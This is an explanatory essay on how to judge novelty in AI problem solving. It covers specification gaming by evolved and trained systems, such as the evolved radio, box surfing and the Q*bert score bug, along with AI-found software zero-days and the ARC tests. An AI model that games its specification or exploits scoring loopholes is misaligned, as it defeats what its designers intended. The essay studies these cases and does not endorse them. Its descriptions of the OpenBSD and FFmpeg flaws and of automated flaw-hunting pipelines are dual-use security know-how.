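Thompson found that only 32 of the 100 cells in the final circuit mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. Engineers normally treat the parts of such a chip as switches that are either on or off, and avoid arrangements in which the parts behave otherwise. The evolutionary search had no such restriction and produced a circuit that depended on the continuous electrical behaviour of the silicon.

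The circuit thus exploited a gap in the engineers' description of the chip, much as the twitching swimmers exploited a gap in a description of water. Thompson, however, scored his candidates on the physical chip, so the circuit worked even though it relied on behavior that didn't match the engineers' description.

Thompson's evolved circuit was less fragile than people sometimes claim. Lehman and colleagues write that it functioned only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, but Thompson measured perfect performance over a range of 10 degrees Celsius, the same range the circuits had experienced during evolution, with some errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When he moved the winning design to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.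 The circuit also gave steady, correct outputs for tones that weren't used during its evolution, if they were above 4,500 or below 1,600 cycles per second.

A physical test doesn't prevent specification gaming, however. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal, on real hardware. The search instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The flaw was in the scoring rather than the physics, because the score depended on the circuit's output and the researchers had not thought to exclude circuits that got their signal from elsewhere.

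Solutions found in simulation can also work in the real world if the simulation is accurate about what matters. The three satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched on 22 March 2006, used an antenna design found by evolutionary search. According to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, engineers ran two evolutionary algorithms, which represented the antenna's shape differently and used different fitness functions, and built the best design from each. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues compared the performance of these antennas with that of a helical antenna the mission's contractor had designed by hand. When the mission's requirements changed during testing, the engineers evolved new designs after making only minimal changes to the algorithms.

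The antenna engineers had two advantages over Punch's physicists. Their calculations of how a wire radiates were much more reliable, and they built and measured the winning designs before relying on them, so a design that exploited a flaw in the simulation would have failed when tested. Their success is good evidence that search can produce useful designs, but not that the search could have recognized a flawed simulation by itself.

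### The same ingenuity, or only the same loop?

Krakovna and colleagues accept most of these facts but draw a different conclusion. They attribute loopholes and brilliant moves to the same ingenuity, and say that which one the designers get depends on whether they specified the task correctly. AlphaGo's designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, unlike the designers of the Lego task. For someone testing a learning algorithm, specification gaming is even a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the goal it was given.

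They also reject the idea that exploits of simulator bugs are irrelevant to the real world. They see such a bug as an example of a "failure of abstraction", a simplifying assumption that turns out to be false. For example, the designers of a system for directing traffic might assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the road network's software has no security flaws, and a capable agent might find one. Thompson's circuit supports this argument because it exploited a false simplification in a physical device.

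Sims's experiments are some direct evidence that the specification determines the outcome. Once he corrected the errors in his simulator, the creatures evolved many interesting ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. He did not need a cleverer evolutionary algorithm to get this result.

But this doesn't establish that the loop contributes ingenuity. If the same process produces both exploits and good solutions, a sceptic can just as well conclude that neither involves ingenuity. We need evidence about the process itself to choose between the two descriptions.

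We can partly test this view against a prediction by Krakovna and colleagues, who expect a very good algorithm to find intricate loopholes that a poorer one would miss, so that gaming should increase with ability. In hide-and-seek, training runs that learned from smaller batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps or, at the later stage, to ride the boxes. The Q\*bert results fit this prediction less well. Chrabaszcz and colleagues gave their simple method and a more specialized one from OpenAI the same computing time. The simple method found the million-point bug, while the best run of the specialized method averaged 12,775 points. Extensive search helped in both cases, but the more sophisticated algorithm didn't always find the loophole.

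The gap view can be made to fit any solution that surprises the designers, because such a solution by definition lies outside what they foresaw. This applies equally to move 37 and to a human colleague's idea that nobody else in the laboratory had considered. The view is informative only with the further claim that the system contributed little, either because the solution was easy to reach or because the system learned nothing it could use elsewhere.

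The falling towers and the networks that ate every other object fit this stronger claim well, but Thompson's circuit fits it less well. There are about 10<sup>542</sup> ways to set 1,800 bits, and his search tested roughly 250,000 of them, far too few for the number of candidates alone to explain its success. The search also depended on slightly better circuits receiving slightly higher scores, which led it step by step toward a good one. Thompson's earlier experiments scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as "on", and those runs failed, so some of the credit belongs to the person who designed the score.

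A solution that is easy for a search to find can still be a good one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real two-wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light. They wondered whether they would get the textbook solution, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side and the robot steers by small corrections. Many of the robots instead spun toward the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance, so the search was always likely to find spinning first. But spinning, which the designers had overlooked, was also the better solution, because it worked better at high speed, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often.

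Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed spectrum has no objective dividing line, and it doesn't sort all these cases cleanly. Krakovna introduced an earlier list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, by describing the category as "somewhat vague" and intended for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. Box surfing is a borderline case. Baker and colleagues count it both among the six strategies that emerged and among the unwanted exploits of their environment. It won the game within the rules as the simulator implemented them, but those rules allowed a kind of movement that nobody had intended.

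Experiments can determine whether a strategy works outside the simulator and whether the system can use what it learned on a different task. The two answers can differ. Thompson's circuit worked on a real chip but did only one job. AlphaGo's value network could judge Go positions it had never encountered, which goes beyond finding a single gap, but it never had to work in a world that differed from its simulator.

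## The view that unknown software flaws are a fair test of novelty

A security flaw in software, or *vulnerability*, is also a gap that designers left. But researchers can search the same program that people run every day, so they needn't worry that a discovery depends on errors in a simulator. Some researchers think that testing models on flaws nobody has reported also solves the harder problem of telling whether a model discovered something or remembered it.

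Contamination is a serious problem in tests that use known flaws, because language models learn from many descriptions of them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a language model that the company announced in April 2026. They asked the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to write attacks on a set of known flaws in the Linux operating system. In a few cases it referred to walkthroughs that other people had published.

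Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days, which are previously unknown software flaws. If nobody knew of a flaw, nobody could have described it in the training data, so a model that finds it can't be repeating an answer. They conclude that such a discovery "must be genuine".

Zero-days have other advantages as a test. People have searched the most important programs for flaws for decades, so few easy ones remain. A computer can check many of the finds automatically by running the program and detecting the crash. Unlike answers to benchmark questions, the finds are also useful, because maintainers can repair the flaws. The test also guarantees designer surprise, since neither the people who set the task nor the people who wrote the software knew about the flaw.

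### From one SQLite flaw to thousands

Google Project Zero (2024), a team that looks for vulnerabilities, reported what it believed was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The agent, Big Sleep, used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro and found the flaw in the database engine SQLite. The team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code as a starting point and asked whether related problems remained elsewhere.

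SQLite numbers the columns of a table from 0 but uses −1 as a marker for a row's identifier. One function treated the marker as an ordinary column number and wrote outside the memory set aside for it. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they learned of it, before the faulty code reached an official release.

The standard automatic way to find such flaws is *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Existing fuzzing set-ups had missed this flaw partly because one left out the affected feature, another tested an older version of the code, and hardly anyone seemed to use a third that would have covered it. The Google team then ran a suitable fuzzer for 150 processor-hours, but it found nothing. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

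Big Sleep found the flaw indirectly. It started with a vague suspicion about a different part of the code, and its first test failed because a component was missing. It switched to another component and triggered a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. But unlike the network that found the million-point bug in Q\*bert, after the crash it could correctly explain the cause and write a one-line input that reproduced it.

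Later finds needed less help or came in larger numbers. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes finding an unknown flaw in Linux's file-sharing code by querying OpenAI's o3 model without tools or an agent harness. He had already been checking that code for flaws himself.

The security company AISLE used its system to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE's system had found. OpenSSL rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. Three dated from 1998 to 2000, and one flaw was older than OpenSSL, which had inherited it from an earlier program.

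According to AISLE's post *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, the company tested its system on live software because it knew of no reliable benchmark that was hard enough, and because OpenSSL's maintainers would judge the reports independently. The maintainers decide which reports deserve a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability, and they reject many. AISLE's staff chose the targets, supervised the system and reviewed its reports, but left the search for flaws to the system. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier endorsed AISLE's description of the result as what AI security research looks like when it works.

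When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected companies and software maintainers access through a programme called Project Glasswing. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

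In November OpenAI reported that a system built around its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and in tests had used 948 of them to gain full control of a machine (Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026)). The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*.

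### How Mythos searched

Carlini and colleagues used the same simple procedure for all the flaws they describe:

1. They put the program and its source code in a *container*, a sealed-off environment with no connection to the internet.
2. They asked the model to rate each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, while one that processed raw data from the internet might get a 5.
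3. They ran many copies of the model in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy received a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability, and a different file to focus on, so that the copies wouldn't all find the same flaw.
4. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess, as often as it needed to. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with an input that triggered it.
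5. For memory errors, a crash detector called AddressSanitizer showed whether the flaw was real.
6. Another copy of the model read the report and judged whether the flaw was real and interesting, which filtered out trivial problems.
7. Human security professionals checked the most severe flaws before Anthropic told the maintainers.

The short prompt matters because designers often build a tool to find flaws they already suspect. A commenter on AISLE's post, who came from academia, complained that many fuzzers seem designed to find only the bugs in the accompanying paper. This objection partly applies to Big Sleep, since Google's team chose where it should start. The Mythos prompt did not name a type of flaw, and the model itself picked the files that looked promising.

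Anthropic also did not train Mythos specifically to find vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. DQN, by contrast, found its tunnel in Breakout, a game it was being trained to play.

The search was cheap compared with expert labour, but many runs failed. The team made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. They found one critical flaw, which had been there for 27 years, and several dozen other flaws. The run that found the critical flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

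Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. This agreement is good evidence that the model can tell a serious flaw from a minor one, but it doesn't measure novelty. Anthropic sent the most severe finds for review first, so the agreement might be lower among the thousands of others.

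Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic *hashes* of several reports. A hash doesn't reveal a document's contents, but once the document is released, people can use the hash to confirm that the company already had it.

### Two old flaws that testing missed

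The OpenBSD flaw was in code that tracks which data another computer has received. If the other computer acknowledges bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, OpenBSD records a *hole* from 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement fills a hole, OpenBSD deletes that hole from its list. If the acknowledgement reveals a further gap, OpenBSD adds a new hole to the end of the list.

If one acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also added a new one, the code would try to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine would crash. This would require the acknowledged range to begin at or before the start of the hole and also after the last byte acknowledged so far. Those conditions seem incompatible, because the hole starts before that last byte.

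However, the byte numbers have 32 bits, so they run in a circle, starting again from zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative. This works when the numbers are less than half a circle apart. At greater distances, the result is too large to store as a positive number, so it comes out negative, an error called *integer overflow*.

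A clock with 16 hours, numbered 0 to 15, shows the error. Suppose the hole starts at 1 and the last acknowledged byte is 3. The number 9 is six hours after 3, so the code correctly places it after 3. But 9 is eight hours after 1, which is half the circle, so subtracting 1 from 9 overflows. The code then places 9 before 1, so 9 meets both conditions.

OpenBSD should have rejected such a distant number. It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start, an omission that is normally harmless. Mythos had to connect this missing check with the crash that looked impossible.

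Random testing is badly suited to finding this combination. On the 16-hour clock, only 9 and 10 satisfy both conditions. On the real clock, only a short run of the 4.3 billion possible numbers satisfies them, and those numbers cause a crash only when the list contains a single hole. Nearly every other input behaves normally, so a fuzzer's results don't show when it is close.

The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video. The video format H.264 divides each frame into one or more *slices*, and each slice into small blocks of pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes has to check whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice, using a table that records a slice number for every position.

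An entry in this table can hold any number from 0 to 65,535. Before FFmpeg decodes a frame, it fills the table with 65,535, a value reserved for positions that don't belong to a slice yet. But the counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. In a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice would get the number 65,535. FFmpeg could then mistake an empty position for part of that slice, treat a nonexistent neighbour as real, and write outside its memory.

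Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so the collision never occurs. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The line gives the wrong answer only for one extreme slice number, so a test can run it without exposing the flaw. Many fuzzers favour inputs that reach new parts of a program, and a frame with 400 slices may reach no more of the code than a frame with four.

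The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical because they think a working attack would be hard to build, but they see it as a sign that language models differ in kind from earlier tools. The comparison with fuzzers supports that view because, unlike a fuzzer, a reader of the code can consider whether the counter might reach the reserved value. But human reviewers could have considered the same question and didn't for 16 years, so the model's advantage over them may come as much from persistent checking as from insight.

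### The limits of automatic checking

AddressSanitizer is a very good tool for confirming memory errors. Anthropic reported 112 flaws found by an earlier Claude model to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them turned out to be real. But AddressSanitizer doesn't show whether a flaw matters for security or whether someone has already reported it.

The findings that language models report may still need a lot of sorting. In a study by the security company Echo, three models searched the same three open-source projects and produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no input could reach, 121 potential flaws were left (Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*).

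Many flaws never cause a crash. A *logic bug* breaks a rule about what the program should do, such as the rule that expired passwords must not work. Often nobody has written the rule down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

The researchers used 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. They gave the model the unrepaired code and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. The model succeeded if an input produced different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code as an agent. When the researchers told it which rule each bug broke, it found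 20. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the program was supposed to do, which the designers of games and simulators usually specify in advance.

This check requires a repaired version, so it works only for bugs that are already known. That brings back the problem of contamination, so the researchers had to question the models about the 21 bugs without showing them any code. In a separate search, they found previously undisclosed logic bugs in software that included macOS, Linux and the compiler for the Rust programming language. When a find is new, someone has to judge whether the odd behaviour is a mistake.

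Mathematical proof is a stricter check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But a proof covers only the properties that someone has chosen to state, so someone still has to decide what the software should do.

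The security company VulnCheck used public records to challenge Anthropic's totals in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public list of flaws in open-source software as of 2 November. Only 217 were marked as fixed, about 1,650 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck considers the small number of repairs a failure. But that number also depends on how much time the maintainers have, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of flaws marked as fixed.

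In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but argues that the rest misreads Anthropic's figures. He adds that the list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. Duplicates and withdrawals make up between 5% and 6% of the list, far too few to suggest that most of the finds are worthless, but 37,966 can't be taken as the number of confirmed discoveries.

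### Unknown flaws with familiar patterns

Carlini and colleagues say they can be "certain" that a zero-day did not appear in the training data. That is slightly too strong, because someone may have described the flaw on a mailing list or repaired it in another version of the program without the maintainers knowing. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws from OpenAI's Linux run. If those discussions began before the model found the flaws, it might have had access to the answers.

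This is much less likely for the OpenBSD flaw, because a public explanation of how to crash OpenBSD machines remotely would probably have prompted a repair long ago. Mythos may well have seen OpenBSD's public source code during training, but many people had also read that code without noticing the flaw.

Echo's results are also weak evidence against simple recall. Its three models came from different companies, which probably train on much of the same public text. If the models had mostly been repeating flaws they had read about, their lists would likely overlap. Only one of the 121 potential flaws appeared on all three lists, and 100 appeared on just one. But the overlap might be small for other reasons, such as a single model finding different flaws each time it runs.

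Different searchers sometimes find the same flaw. A human researcher reported one of the twelve OpenSSL flaws 33 days after AISLE did, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits both. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE and Anthropic independently found one of the flaws OpenSSL repaired in April 2026. These cases show that other people and systems could find at least some of the flaws at about the same time, though they don't show that anyone copied.

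A more serious objection is that an unknown flaw may be a close variant of known ones. Programmers have long known about integer overflow and about reserved values that collide with real data, and a modern language model's training data must contain many examples of both.

Attackers often succeed by looking for variants of flaws that have already been repaired. Google's team designed Big Sleep to do the same, because the team thought this task suited language models better than an open-ended search. Even so, the flaw Big Sleep found was only loosely related to the code change it started from.

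The SQLite and FFmpeg flaws also resemble each other. SQLite used −1 as its special marker, and FFmpeg's programmers filled their table with −1, which a 16-bit entry stores as 65,535. Google published a detailed account of the SQLite flaw well over a year before Anthropic announced the one in FFmpeg, so Mythos may have learned from that account or from others like it.

But knowing about the SQLite flaw would not reveal the one in FFmpeg. The SQLite function treated a reserved marker value as a column number, whereas FFmpeg had a counter with no limit that could reach such a value. A model that had read about SQLite would still have to recognize the general danger in unfamiliar code and work out how many slices would trigger it. Carlini and colleagues partly credit "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" for the model's success, and note that most human experts also rely on known types of flaw.

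Finding zero-days is therefore much better evidence that a model can solve new instances of a known kind of problem than that it can recognize a new kind. To test the second ability, researchers could remove every description of one type of flaw from a model's training data and see whether it could still find flaws of that type. That would be hard to do thoroughly, because programmers discuss such flaws in textbooks, code comments and notes on routine bug fixes.

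## The view that only controlled tests on unseen tasks measure novelty

Some researchers trust only tests that use newly invented problems kept secret until the test. Preparing such a test is easier than removing a whole type of flaw from a model's training data. These researchers can accept that move 37 was good and that the OpenBSD flaw was real, but they object that nobody knows enough about what those systems had already learned, how often they would fail on similar problems, or how people would have done under the same conditions.

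### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a single task without making it better at handling new situations. One way is to build in knowledge. If a programmer writes an answer to every question a chatbot might receive, the chatbot will do well, but only because the programmer worked out the answers.

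Developers can also raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations together with the right responses. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the response paired with it. This program hardly generalizes, but it could master any video game if its developers stored enough situations, and they can generate as many as they want from the game.

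OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can play well with a new character on the first try.

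We can safely assume that a person who plays chess at a high level is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and people have to use a general ability to learn it. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine, which may have acquired the skill in some other way. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

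In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Chollet presents his definition of intelligence as useful rather than as the only correct one. Someone who rejects it can still accept that skill at a familiar task is poor evidence of skill at unfamiliar ones.

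### Degrees of generalization

By *generalization* Chollet means the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. He distinguishes four degrees.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible game |
| Local | New examples of a known task | A program that sorts new photos of cats and dogs after seeing many labelled ones |
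| Broad | A wide range of related tasks, including situations its creators could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A human being |

The table doesn't specify whose earlier experience counts. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests. A particular puzzle could be new to the program, but Evans had worked out in advance how to solve puzzles of that type. Chollet would say that the program showed *system-centric* generalization, because it handled situations it had not met before, but not *developer-aware* generalization, which requires situations that are also new to the developers. In effect, he treats the developers as part of the system, so anything they knew and built in counts as prior knowledge.

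On this view, an unexpected solution to a problem the developers already know is not enough to show novel problem solving. DQN surprised its developers by digging a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout, but they had chosen the game and knew it well.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet also proposed a formal measure of intelligence. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

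A system scores well if it becomes skilled at a task that demands a lot of generalization, with little relevant knowledge at the start and little practice. The full measure averages this score over many tasks, giving more weight to tasks that people value.

Chollet expresses the last three quantities as lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If someone who already had the untrained system could produce that program with 800 further bits, the system supplied a fifth of the solution, so its prior knowledge is 0.2. Experience is the amount of relevant, new information that the system receives during training, also as a share of the solution's length. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

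Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing given the untrained system and the shortest program that handles all the practice examples perfectly. Chollet gives an example with points on a line, each labelled true or false. The practice points are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A very short program that labels a point true if it is above zero fits both. But it fails on a test point of −0.1 whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest program that fits the practice examples needs a lot of changes to work on the test.

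Suppose two systems each start with prior knowledge of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. One learns from 0.2 units of experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. The other needs to see the same information five times, so its experience is 1.0 and it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. They would get equal scores on an ordinary test of skill. A system that could already do the task before any practice would score close to zero, because it had almost nothing left to generalize.

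Nobody can calculate the measure exactly because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, so it works better as a guide to designing tests. The tasks should be new to the system and its developers, and all test-takers should start with similar knowledge and have limited practice.

### Grid puzzles with a few examples

Chollet published a test along these lines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with his theory. People now call it ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle contains about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then receives another input grid and has to choose the size of the matching output grid and fill in every cell. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally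 allowed three tries, but the organizers now allow two.

In one of the puzzles, the solver has to pick the object that appears most often in the input. Suppose the first pair has three red shapes, two blue ones and a green one, and the output is the red shape. The rule might be to pick the most common shape or to pick the red one. If blue shapes are the most common in the second pair and the output is blue, the solver can rule out picking red. A third pair might eliminate another guess, such as picking the shape nearest the top. The solver then counts the shapes in the test grid and draws the most common one.

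The solver can't recall the right rule, because every puzzle follows a different one, but it does need some basic knowledge. Chollet limited this to *Core Knowledge*, a set of assumptions that, according to some developmental psychologists, people are born with. It covers objects, agents with goals, counting with small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry and being inside something. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats, so a system trained on text from the internet should gain little from most of it.

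Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles and kept the other 200 private for testing. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that every puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The organizers included a puzzle only if at least two people from the general public had solved it without training.

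### Games with no instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation co-founded by Chollet that now runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with turn-based games. The foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells an AI model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit its moves.

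ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20, in which the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol to make it match before bringing it to another object. A first-time player knows none of this. They might press a key to see what moves, then notice that only some moves change the symbol. A second symbol elsewhere on the map might suggest that the two should match. They would still have to plan a route that makes the right changes in the right order. If the level ends, they guessed correctly. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

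The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to make the games different from each other and from existing video games. They compared solution programs, an idea close to Chollet's measure. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

The designers also tested whether a player could win by chance, because random search had worked too well on some preview games. The best entry in a preview competition completed 18 levels in 255,964 moves, or about 14,000 for each one completed. It mostly learned which actions changed the picture and then tried them. For the final version, the designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they were more lenient with the opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

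Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first encounter with it. ARC Prize summarizes this as "Humans score 100%", which means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

### Scoring a level

ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for learning a game in few moves. To set the human baseline for a level, the designers rank everyone who completed it by the number of actions they took, and choose the person in the middle, or the slower of the two middle ones. If this person needed *h* actions and the AI system needs *a*, the system's score for the level is

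S = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>,

except that the ratio *h* / *a* can't count as more than 1.15.

Suppose five people complete a level in 9, 11, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The baseline is 12. A system that needs 16 actions scores (12 / 16)<sup>2</sup> = 0.5625, or about 56%. With 24 actions it would score 25%, and with 60, 4%. The organizers stop a run at about 60 actions, five times the baseline, because further play is expensive and could add very little to the score.

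Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. If the system scores 56.25% on each of the first three levels and then gets stuck, its score for the game is 0.5625 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 22.5%. The final result is the average score over all the games.

The baseline leaves out people who failed the level, so it sets a higher standard than average human performance. However, the formula counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. The test therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much computation.

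The designers set the limit of 1.15 because they worried that a system might find an exploit that completed a 20-action level in 2 actions, and that this one result would distort the score for the whole game. Under the limit, such an exploit earns hardly more credit than ordinary good play. That is sensible in a test of efficient learning, but testers can't tell from a high score whether the system found anything they had overlooked.

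Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. But the benchmark has been saturated under some test conditions since September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What a controlled test adds to a real-world find

Test designers can limit *prior exposure*, meaning what the system has already seen. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' servers. The other half are for a competition, and very few people have access to them. The foundation ignores scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

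A test can also limit the number of attempts. Mythos's many failed runs on OpenBSD cost money but did not make finding the flaw any less impressive. In ARC-AGI-3, every wasted move lowers the score. The foundation counts only the first time a person plays a game, so the human baseline excludes practice.

Real-world finds usually lack a human baseline. Nobody recorded how many skilled people had examined the faulty part of OpenBSD's code, or for how long, so we don't know how hard the flaw was for people to find. For each ARC-AGI-3 game, the foundation knows how many people tried it, how many finished and how many moves they made.

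Finally, a test includes the failures. A game the system can't solve adds a zero to the average, whereas a developer collecting surprising results has no particular reason to record the runs where nothing surprising happened. A score of 60% on hidden games is a better basis than the discovery of a 27-year-old flaw for predicting how the system would do on the next hidden game.

### Training for the puzzles

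These controls work only if the hidden tasks are new to the system, and critics object that developers can train for any fixed format. Competition entrants have tried both of the ways of gaining skill that Chollet warned about. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The 2025 winner relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles and trained further on the examples in each test puzzle. It scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

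Chollet and Knoop's report on the 2025 competition also describes signs of contamination in a commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The organizers give models the grids as numbers from 0 to 9 and don't mention ARC or any colours. But while solving a puzzle, Gemini wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They can't tell whether Google included it on purpose, or how much it helped.

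This is strong evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, because the colour code can be learned from the public ones. The greater danger is that hidden puzzles resemble public ones closely enough for practice to help. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden one may differ only slightly from one the model has practised. The test would then measure what Chollet calls local generalization instead of broad generalization.

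Training on other puzzles can't explain every success. CompressARC, a very small neural network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. But Liao and Gu knew the puzzle format when they designed the network, so the result is better evidence of system-centric than of developer-aware generalization.

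To address this problem, the designers deliberately made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. This helps, but *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that developers can still generate large numbers of games in the same general style. The official leaderboard therefore aims to exclude systems that their developers prepared specially for the test. Outsiders can't easily check whether a commercial model was prepared this way when its training data is secret.

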